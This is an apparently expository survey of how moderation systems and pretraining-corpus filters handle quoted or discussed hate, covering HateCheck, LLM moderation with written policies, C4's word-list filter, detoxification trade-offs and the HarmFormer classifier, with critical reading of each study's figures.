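*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of tests designed to expose such shortcuts. The researchers interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, and several said that moderation systems flagged people for quoting abuse to call it out. From the interviews and earlier research, the researchers developed 29 tests, with 3,728 short English sentences in total. Eighteen tests consist of hateful sentences, and the other eleven consist of harmless sentences, each made by changing a hateful one as little as possible. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

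One test has 173 sentences that quote hate to denounce it. The researchers ran it on two commercial services, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, and on two versions of the open language model BERT, which they had trained on different sets of labelled tweets.

| System | Denunciations wrongly flagged | Hateful sentences caught, all tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT, first set of tweets | 73.4% | 75.5% |
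| BERT, second set of tweets | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Perspective | 84.4% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja | 20.2% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja wrongly flagged few denunciations because it flagged very little of anything. Perspective caught the most hate but also flagged 96% of sentences that negated a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

Perspective handled swearing much better. It caught every hateful sentence in the profanity test and passed 98% of the harmless ones, so it could tell apart different uses of the same swear word. Röttger and colleagues thought the models would probably improve with more training examples of counterspeech and negation. Their test sentences average about nine words, which makes them far shorter than the web pages a pretraining filter must judge. A good score also shows only that a model lacks one specific weakness.

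### GPT-4 and the difference between use and mention

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether larger language models could distinguish use from mention, and whether failing to do so led them to flag counterspeech. They paired hateful statements with replies written by experts, and false claims about Covid vaccines with replies from social media users and recruited writers. The first task was to classify a text as using or mentioning the harmful language. The second, which is closer to what a filter does, was to detect whether the text was hateful or, for the vaccine texts, whether it was misinformation.

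GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate on both tasks. In distinguishing use from mention, it mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. In detecting hate and misinformation, it wrongly classified 8.9% of the replies to hate as hateful and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation, and it missed 20.0% of the hateful statements. Perspective's identity-attack score did worse, flagging 21.1% of the replies to hate and missing a third of the hateful statements.

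The two kinds of mistake tended to occur together. Across both subjects, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies on which it had misjudged use and mention, but only 4.5% of the others. One mistake may not have caused the other, since a confusingly worded reply could produce both. The evidence also comes almost entirely from misinformation, where the rates were 16.0% and 4.2%. For hate they were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, the hate sample appears to have been only about 90 replies, and the margin of error on the 20.0% figure is almost nine percentage points either way.

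GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, compared with 9.8% of those that did not, even though quotation marks are the clearest sign of a mention. Few replies contained them, however. The researchers suggest that people who quote word for word tend to quote more severe language. The error rate also varied with the group under attack, from 12.2% for replies about Jewish people to zero for replies about disabled people.

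The models did better when a reply called a claim "fake" or "lies" than when it calmly explained how mRNA vaccines work. If this holds more widely, neutral reporting is more likely than open condemnation to be removed by mistake. The Oversight Board had the same concern about Meta's human reviewers.

### Prompts that teach the distinction

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by changing the prompt. Their most effective version defined use and mention, stated that quoting hate to rebut it is not hateful, gave five worked examples and told the model to reason before answering. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate, down from 8.9%, and still caught 77.6% of hateful statements, compared with 80.0% before. For misinformation, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of replies, down from 10.2%, and still caught 89.6% of misinformation, compared with 92.0% before.

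The prompt reduced detection more in the older GPT-3.5, which produced 73% fewer false positives on misinformation but also caught 27% less real misinformation. The worked examples of mention were explicit rebuttals, similar to the replies in the test, so the results may not apply to a court judgment or a news story that quotes hate without arguing against it.

### Commercial moderation services in 2024

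*Lost in Moderation* tested Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. On HateXplain, a dataset of mostly explicit posts, the services wrongly flagged between 41% (OpenAI) and 77% (Google) of the harmless posts. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of veiled hate speech, they missed between 33% (OpenAI) and 75% (Perspective) of the hateful sentences.

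To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a score, and two of them read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged sentences. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives, while sentences that merely described or neutrally mentioned a group accounted for between 22% (Perspective) and 53% (Google). The counterspeech figure also depends on how much counterspeech the test sets contained, so a low figure doesn't mean that the services handled it well. The two readers judged that between 2% and 13% of the supposed false positives were in fact hateful.

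### Newer models on the same test

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four large language models from Chinese developers for *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones was between 95.3% and 96.6%. By the same calculation, Perspective scored about 69% in 2020.

One of the four, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 denunciations, or 15.6%. Its explanations identified the text as quoting someone but still cited the quoted words as grounds for flagging it. If those explanations reflect how the model decided, it recognised the quotation but misunderstood the rule, treating the repetition of an insult as hateful in itself. A model's stated reasons do not always match the process that produced its answer, though.

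HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may be in newer models' training data, which would inflate their scores. But none of these four models is among the strongest available. The frontier model that Yadav and Bhardwaj tested on Hinglish sentences made no mistakes.

### Giving the model a written policy

A conventional classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, so changing the rule usually means labelling new examples and retraining. With a large language model, a developer can instead write the rule into the model's instructions. Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are turning to this method as Google retires Perspective. It would let a developer write a purpose exception in ordinary language and revise it in minutes, provided that the model applies the exception as written.

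*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models one criterion at a time. The first covered offensive wording. The second covered the writer's harmful intent and exempted quotation, criticism, reporting and neutral discussion. The third covered usable instructions for causing harm, which British terrorism law also separates from encouragement.

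The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language under the wording criterion, even though that criterion excluded such language unless it was severe, repeated or dominant. They also struggled to distinguish intent from instructions. When the correct verdicts on these two criteria differed, GPT-5.2 got both right for only 29% of texts in a set of online comments and 17% in a set of chatbot conversations. Llama, one of the open models, flagged a question about how to get away with murder as meeting both criteria, although the question contains no instructions.

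The "correct" answers came from a formula applied to another model's ratings. When five people labelled a sample of 200 texts, their majority verdict matched the formula on 84% of the texts for intent and 98% for instructions. Pairs of labellers agreed about intent only 71% of the time on average, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Written definitions can also affect detection more for some groups than for others. Wang and Song found that Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which explicitly protects people on the basis of sex, reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 gave that omission as its reason for no longer flagging 13 attacks on immigrants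 that it had previously caught.

An exception for acceptable uses can also make a model more lenient toward harmful ones. Chance and Chang tested older models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. When they told ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Giving the models definitions brought GPT-4o's labels closer to those of community members but made Llama 3's worse. The models repeated the definitions' wording to justify either verdict, so an explanation that cites the policy is weak evidence that the model applied it.

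### Policies more permissive than a model's training

A purpose exception may require a model to allow text it was trained to reject. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often two small open models would do this. They first asked both models to decide whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets, without giving them a policy. They then told the models to remove only explicit dehumanisation based on protected characteristics. Under that policy, Llama-3.1-8B reversed 50.9% of its initial removals and Mistral-7B reversed 73.4%.

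The researchers probably overstate resistance to the new policy by treating the remaining removals as evidence of it. They counted every tweet that a model had first removed as a conflict with the permissive policy, but 150 of the 500 tweets were labelled hate speech, and a model that kept removing a dehumanising tweet was following its instructions. The figures show that a permissive policy changes many decisions, but not how many of the remaining removals went against the policy.

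After further training on examples labelled under the permissive policy, Llama's reversal rate rose to 60.6%, while Mistral's fell to 64.0%. These figures have the same problem, because a model that had learned the policy well would still remove dehumanising tweets.

### Deciding by precedent

Two Chinese platforms have tried giving a model decided cases to work from, as common-law judges rely on precedent. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, which moderates videos on Kuaishou. Human moderators first decide whether a video breaks the rules and how. A large model writes an explanation for each decision, and a smaller model trains on the explanations and verdicts. The platform updates its policy by adding newly decided videos and retraining, as often as daily. In live trials, KuaiMod reduced the rate at which users reported videos by 20%. This doesn't show that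 fewer videos were wrongly removed, because removing more videos can also reduce reports.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, developed a system called CaseLaw for the social platform Xiaohongshu that needs no retraining when the policy changes. It decides each post in four steps:

1. A model extracts the passages most relevant to a possible violation, word for word, and adds a summary of the post's main claim, its topic and its type of expression.
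2. A second model converts this record into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar it is to other records.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 decided posts.
4. Each case votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and the label with the most votes wins.

If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post. To change the policy, moderators relabel the relevant cases. The test set contained 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, and a policy change had altered the labels of 10,000 of them. CaseLaw outperformed prompted and retrained models before and after the change, with precision of up to 86.8% and recall of up to 90.1% for individual risk levels.

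Precedents could help with quotation, because moderators can add a wrongly removed news report to the library with the correct label. Meta had no such simple remedy when it lost its guidance on Öcalan, because its classifiers might already have learned from the mistaken removals. But CaseLaw deliberately preserves a post's riskiest phrases, so a post that condemns an insult may closely resemble the insult. It will get the right label only if the library contains enough similar condemnations to outvote the abuse. CaseLaw stores the reasons for each past decision for auditors but does not use them in the vote, whereas a judge can explain why a precedent does not apply to a new case.

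## Word lists and toxicity scores in the first web corpora

The researchers who built the first large web corpora sorted hundreds of millions of whole pages with much cruder tools than the language models that moderate posts today.

### One listed word was enough

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, started as a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes the rules that reduced it to about 750 gigabytes of English. The researchers dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages containing "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. They also dropped every page containing any word on Shutterstock's list, regardless of the page's length or how the word was used.

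"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer," which introduced the C4 corpus, grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with the tasks it studied. The stated reason for removing offensive language therefore had little to do with harm.

According to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024), Shutterstock's list has 403 entries and seems to have fewer neutral words than a public list of 958 words. Shutterstock's list does, however, include the word "sex".

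In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter, so readers can see how much the list removed.

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule like this is especially likely to remove court judgments, investigative reports and book chapters.

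### What was on the removed pages

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% could still be harmful, because the clusters indicate only a page's topic, and a page about politics can be hateful.

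The researchers also checked which of 22 kinds of identity term were most likely to be removed. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more likely to be removed than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read small samples of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Most of the pages in both samples were offensive or sexual, so the list often removed what its users wanted to remove.

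The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model to estimate which variety of English each page was in, and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are less certain than they look because the model was trained on tweets and may have assigned some web pages to a dialect because of the same informal or vulgar words that triggered their removal.

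The researchers recommended against using blocklists to build web corpora. They also predicted that models trained on corpora filtered this way would perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train models to test this.

### Detoxified models and minority dialects

Two other groups looked for this effect in 2021. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four ways of making the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One was further training on non-toxic comments, and the other three steered or screened what the model wrote. All four reduced toxic output.

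They measured the side effects with perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African American English with White-aligned equivalents. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on the African American English versions. With another steering method at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times higher on those versions than on the White-aligned ones.

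Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Raters who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and because many abusive comments target minorities, the names of those groups become linked to the "toxic" label. The study shows how biased labels can affect a finished model, but it doesn't show the effects of C4's word list, because none of the four methods filtered a pretraining corpus.

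In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored C4's documents with Perspective and made three filtered versions of the corpus, each excluding documents above a different toxicity threshold. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version, had each model continue each prompt 25 times, and recorded how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored as toxic.

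| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found the models' output less toxic after filtering. This is good evidence that even a crude filter can make a model less likely to produce abuse.

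But the strictest filter left a model that predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Some of that loss may come from training on only 22% of the documents. The filtered models also did worse on sentences about female actors than on those about male actors, while the unfiltered model predicted both almost equally well. Filtering most hurt predictions of sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than those about any other ethnic group tested. It also hurt predictions of African American English more than those of White-aligned English.

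Perspective's toxicity scores became less reliable as the models improved. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the remaining high scores. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower the score might mostly teach the model to avoid certain subjects.

Welbl and colleagues also tried leaving the corpus unfiltered and using a separate classifier to pick the least toxic of up to four outputs. This reduced the toxic-output rates to 5% for harmless prompts and 31% for toxic ones, lower than the strictest corpus filter achieved. Combining the two methods reduced them to 1% and 8%. Output screening avoids discarding training text, but it has to run every time someone uses the model, and anyone with their own copy of the model can switch it off.

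### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

A model may need to recognise abuse even if its developer never wants it to produce any. Moderation is an example, since many moderation classifiers are language models with further training.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. They started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, removed documents above various Perspective scores, and pretrained a model on each result. They then fine-tuned each model on the same labelled examples of toxic language and compared how well it identified new ones. The most heavily filtered model produced the least toxic output but was the worst at identifying toxic language. Welbl and colleagues had seen a smaller sign of the same trade-off. A toxicity classifier built on their most strictly filtered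 model scored 0.73 on a combined measure of precision and recall, down from 0.78.

The model that best recognized toxic text was trained on a corpus from which researchers had removed the *least* toxic documents. Later researchers went further and added toxic text.

Filtering also affected how well the models answered questions on unrelated subjects. When it left 61% of the corpus, the average score fell by 2.7 points, though Longpre and colleagues caution that this might just reflect the smaller corpus. But the score rose by 1.7 points with the reverse filter, which left 92% of the text, and fell by 0.7 points with a moderate toxicity filter, which left 95%. The amount of text therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation, although differences this small could partly be noise.

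One possible reason is that toxic text is often well written. In the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, the researchers found that books had the most profane, toxic and sexual content but also scored highly for quality. When they left the books out of training, the model produced less toxic text but was worse at recognising it.

These models were tiny compared with current ones such as Reflection AI's Beam, a 2026 model with about 501 billion parameters. The experiments show that the trade-off existed in small models, but they cannot show how large it is in a model of Beam's size.

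### Whose names the filters remove

For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on newer web pages from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They matched the people named on those pages to entries in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them by gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of sentences that each filter removed.

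| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List based on Hatebase, a database of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, score of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check, score of 0.8 or more | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

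Shutterstock's list removed sentences naming Western women at almost twice the rate of sentences naming Western men. Part of the gap comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women named in the sentences that the word lists and classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women before filtering. According to the survey, removing such material is not necessarily bad, so the gap alone doesn't show that the list discarded women's testimony or journalism about women.

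The words that triggered removals show the mistakes more clearly. One of the five most frequent matches for Shutterstock's list was "dick", which is also a man's name. If the matching ignored capital letters, a sentence about Dick Cheney would count as obscene. The most frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "married to" and "slave", and a filter that removes sentences containing "slave" will remove much of the writing about the history of slavery.

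The classifiers often disagreed. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who chooses between two "toxicity" filters is therefore also choosing which text counts as toxic.

A quality filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences overall, but only about 10% of those that word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful.

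### Four filters, three guardrails and two students

The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues added three guardrail models, which screen what people type into a chatbot and what it replies. They were Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. The four pretraining filters were Shutterstock's list, the Hatebase list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

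Shutterstock's list of 403 words agreed moderately with two of the guardrails, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The list could capture much of what a modern model detects, or the modern models could also rely heavily on particular words.

The researchers also compared groups, using only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Among these, the list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages are better evidence of which filter flagged a sentence than of how often a mention of transgender people on the web triggers any filter.

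Two linguistics undergraduates annotated the 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. They gave the same answer on 85% of the sentences, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.46 on the same scale.

The students' reasons for keeping sentences are more informative than the totals. They cited practical information for 76 sentences, a political viewpoint for 54, and first-person testimony for only 16. Among the sentences they wanted to keep, the Dolma classifier had flagged one describing how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, and the guardrails had flagged one advertising call girls in Hyderabad. The stated reason for keeping the advertisement was concern that sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented. Neither sentence discusses harm, so the 88.5%, which already comes from a sample weighted towards disagreement,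 is not an estimate of how much reporting, research or testimony the filters remove.

### The case for crude filters

The most obvious argument for a word list is that it takes little computation. Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw web pages for Beam and still had 97 billion after removing exact duplicates. If checking a page took a millisecond, one processor would need about three years to check them all. At a second per page, it would need about 3,000 years. Developers can split the work across thousands of processors, but the slower check would still take 1,000 times as much processor time.

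This is a reason not to run a large model on every page, but it doesn't necessarily justify using a word list. Reflection had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents for quality, trained a small classifier on those labels, and used it to sort the rest. A developer could do the same for harm.

Word lists also give the same page the same result every time, and anyone can find the word that got a page removed and argue for deleting it from the list. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because its word list and filtering rule were public. Outsiders can't rerun a private classifier, and researchers may soon be unable to reproduce filters that relied on Perspective because Google is retiring it.

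Word lists need maintenance, but Shutterstock's list no longer receives any, according to its successor, *LDNOOBW V2*. The new version has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, merged from lists around the web, and its compilers are still asking native speakers to review the entries. Merging lists catches more harmful text but also brings in every ambiguous word from the earlier lists.

Some developers accept such mistakes because they have more text than they need. *Fietje* (2024) describes a small Dutch language model whose developers removed every document containing a word on a list that deliberately included ambiguous terms such as "zak", an insult that also means "bag". They were further training an existing model, and preferred losing good documents to keeping bad ones. They planned to add other methods, such as automatic classification, in later versions.

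The argument that there is text to spare is weaker for kinds of writing that are already rare. Only 0.07% of the documents in the filtered C4 were in African American English, so the pages in that dialect that the word list removed would have been hard to replace. The same may be true of testimony by survivors of a particular atrocity or court opinions on a particular kind of threat.

### What developers disclose

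The eight kinds of method that Stranisci and Hardmeier found in technical reports are:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia
- selecting pages by a signal such as links that Reddit users had upvoted
- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and other fixed rules
- blocklists of web addresses
- involving people in choosing or writing the text
- applying the company's own safety policy.

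The survey found no mention of any method for another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. It also found that disclosure had declined. Many early developers did not consider harmful content. Criticism of web-trained models later prompted a group of developers to publish their filters and sometimes the unfiltered text. More recent reports tend to be vague. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, refers only to "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". The survey names Dolma and RefinedWeb, two openly documented corpora, as exceptions.

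Reporting still varied in 2026. The report on the small German-language model described its word lists, whereas *Beam Model Technical Report* covers harm filtering briefly and gives no thresholds, removal rates or error rates for it. Thresholds alone would not show how much text was removed. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of C4's documents when they removed everything scoring above 0.2 on Perspective, while Longpre and colleagues kept only 61% of their version of C4 with a looser threshold of 0.3.

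Reflection documents its other filters in much more detail. It gives token counts for each stage of quality filtering, which reduced its English-language and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. It also reports the precision (98.2%) and recall (96.5%) of the filter that detects blank pages in scanned documents. The company could evidently measure and publish a filter's mistakes, but it doesn't report how often it discarded good pages as harmful.

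Reflection also found a problem much like the one in C4. Standard quality rules would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens from the technical web pages in its final corpus. The company avoided this by sorting pages into mathematics, code, science and general text, and writing separate rules for each. A harm filter could likewise identify a page as a court opinion or medical text before deciding what an offensive word on it means.

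## Filters that separate discussion from promotion

A toxicity score sorts pages into two groups, so a news report that quotes a threat must count as either harmful or harmless. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), added a third group for pages that discuss harm without promoting it. The researchers then trained a small model called HarmFormer to sort web pages into the three groups. It recognises pornography well but is much worse at recognising hate.

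### Safe, topical and toxic

A safe page has nothing to do with any of the harms in the scheme. A topical page discusses a harm neutrally or critically, and the researchers want developers to keep such pages in the training data. A toxic page promotes a harm or helps people commit it. Each page gets a separate label for each of five kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
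| Hate and violence | Reports on extremists, criticism of violent ideologies | Promotion of racial hatred, endorsement of terrorism |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories, studies of bias | Health disinformation, political radicalisation |
| Sexual content | Sexual health advice, nudity in art | Graphic exploitation, normalising non-consensual acts |
| Illegal activities | Computer security advice, debate about drug policy | Guides to fraud, promotion of darknet markets |
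| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romanticising suicide, pro-anorexia communities |

The toxic group includes both encouragement and practical instructions, which British terrorism law treats separately. The topical group roughly matches what a purpose exception protects, though it also includes material such as lessons in ethical hacking.

### From 491 pages to three million

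The researchers built the filter in five steps:

1. They took a million random pages from Common Crawl and asked GPT-4o to pick out anything remotely connected with the five harms. It picked about 50,000.
2. They chose 491 pages covering all the harms, along with some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts labelled each page independently and discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
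3. They wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, with worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering, and refined it through repeated testing.
4. They used the prompt to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web corpus.
5. They trained HarmFormer on about a quarter of a million of those pages, leaving out most of the safe ones. It has only 149 million parameters, so it is far cheaper to run than GPT-4o.

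The table shows how well the prompt and HarmFormer identified toxic pages. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.

| Kind of harm | Prompt: precision | Prompt: recall | Prompt: F1 | HarmFormer: precision | HarmFormer: recall | HarmFormer: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
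| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Toxic overall | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The prompt's scores measure agreement with the experts, while HarmFormer's measure agreement with the prompt, so the two sets are not comparable. HarmFormer's 0.88 on self-inflicted harm means that it reproduces the prompt's labels well, perhaps including the wrong ones. The prompt's precision in this category was only 0.59. It caught about ten of the twelve toxic pages and wrongly flagged about seven others. Twelve pages are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result is awkward for Mendu and colleagues, who give an article on suicide prevention as an example of what older filters wrongly remove.

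On the same 491 pages, Google's Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. These figures imply that Perspective and the new prompt each wrongly flagged about 20 pages, but the prompt caught many more toxic pages. To catch as many, Perspective would have needed a lower threshold, which would probably have wrongly flagged more discussion of harm.

The prompt's score may also be too high, because the researchers say they refined the prompt to do better on this same set of pages, although they also mention separate development data. The prompt did not work as well with other models. Its F1 fell to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash, and it caught only 3% of toxic pages with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do with the same prompt.

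### Pages that only report hate

Most of HarmFormer's false positives were what the researchers call reporting pages, which describe a hateful statement or violent incident without justifying it. The researchers also attribute the prompt's low scores on hate and violence to this kind of page, so HarmFormer was trained partly on reporting pages that the prompt had mislabeled.

Neutral reports of hateful speech may be especially hard to recognise because they contain the hateful words and little open disapproval. Gligorić and colleagues found a similar weakness with short comments. Sexual content is probably easier to sort because pornographic pages and health clinics' pages tend to use different vocabulary.

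Length may add to the problem. HarmFormer reads at most 1,024 tokens, and the pages that C4's word list removed were longer than that on average. If a long article opens with a quoted threat and criticises it only near the end, the criticism may fall past the limit. Doubling the limit from 512 tokens raised the overall F1 from 0.83 to 0.85.

One test of HarmFormer used labels that did not come from the prompt. It covered 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had released for testing moderation systems. HarmFormer caught 84% of the harmful texts but also flagged about 21% of the harmless ones, giving it a precision of 0.64. Perspective flagged about 5% of the harmless texts but missed almost half of the harmful ones. However, short texts are a poor substitute for web pages, and the harmless ones were not necessarily discussions of harm.

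### How much discussion a filter would remove

A filter's precision depends on the mix of pages it is applied to. HarmFormer's test set contained a far smaller share of safe pages than the web does, so its precision of 0.88 would not hold for a whole corpus. The prompt's labels for the three million pages give a rough idea of the real mix.

| Corpus | Toxic | Topical | Toxic: hate and violence | Topical: hate and violence | Toxic: sexual |
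|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |

C4 has a much smaller share of toxic sexual pages than Common Crawl, as expected after filtering with Shutterstock's list, but its share of toxic pages about hate and violence is no smaller. C4 and FineWeb also have a larger share of topical pages than Common Crawl, partly because their quality filters remove many shopping sites and leave a higher proportion of news, health and legal pages.

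To illustrate, suppose a filter is run on a million C4 pages, which would include about 21,000 toxic pages and 68,100 topical ones. If it catches 81% of the toxic pages, which is HarmFormer's overall recall, and wrongly flags an assumed 20% of the topical pages, it would remove about 17,000 toxic pages and 13,600 topical ones. About 44% of the removed pages would then be discussion. The next table keeps the recall at 81% and varies the error rate on topical pages.

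| Topical pages wrongly flagged | Topical pages removed | Discussion as a share of removals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 13,620 | 44% |
| 10% | 6,810 | 29% |
| 5% | 3,405 | 17% |
| 2% | 1,362 | 7% |
| 1% | 681 | 4% |

Discussion would stay below a tenth of the removals only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than about 2.8% of topical pages. Mendu and colleagues do not report this error rate for either system. Their scores suggest a rate of around 9% for the GPT-4o prompt on the expert-labelled pages, if all of the roughly 20 false positives were topical.

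Hate and violence would need a much better filter, because topical pages in that category outnumber toxic ones by about nine to one in C4. HarmFormer's recall in the category is 44%, so in every million pages it would catch about 1,300 of the 3,000 toxic ones. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of the 28,000 topical pages, it would remove 1,400 of them, and more than half of the pages it removed would be discussion.

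The illustration is based on a filter that never flags a safe page, which makes the losses look smaller. A million C4 pages would include about 911,000 safe ones, and flagging 1% of them would remove about 9,100 more pages.

A developer might reasonably care more about how much discussion the filter keeps than about what the removed pages contain. In the first row of the table, the filter keeps 80% of the topical pages, which could be plenty for common subjects. But the wrongly removed pages are unlikely to be spread evenly across kinds of writing. If most of them are neutral reporting of hate, that kind of writing could lose far more than a fifth of its pages.

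### Political judgements in the labels

Mendu and colleagues give a real page as an example of each label. Their toxic example for hate and violence is an article on peaktrans.org, a site named after a phrase used by critics of transgender activism. The article's URL includes the words "woke Britain". Their example for ideological harm is a Reddit thread whose title is a rude question about conservatives.

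The pages may be more hostile than their addresses and titles suggest. But neither title clearly fits the written definitions. The definition of hate lists racial or ethnic hatred, terrorism and targeted harassment, and the definition of ideological harm lists health disinformation, radicalisation and pseudoscience. One page seems to attack a cause associated with the left and the other attacks the right, so the pair does not suggest that the filter favours one party, but the filter may be counting angry political argument as harm.

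The topical examples come from Britannica, BBC Earth, Utah State University, IBM and the International Association for Suicide Prevention. If the training pages follow the same pattern, a model could learn to recognise an institution's polished style instead of a page's stance. It might then keep a broadcaster's report of a threat but discard a blog post by the person who received it.

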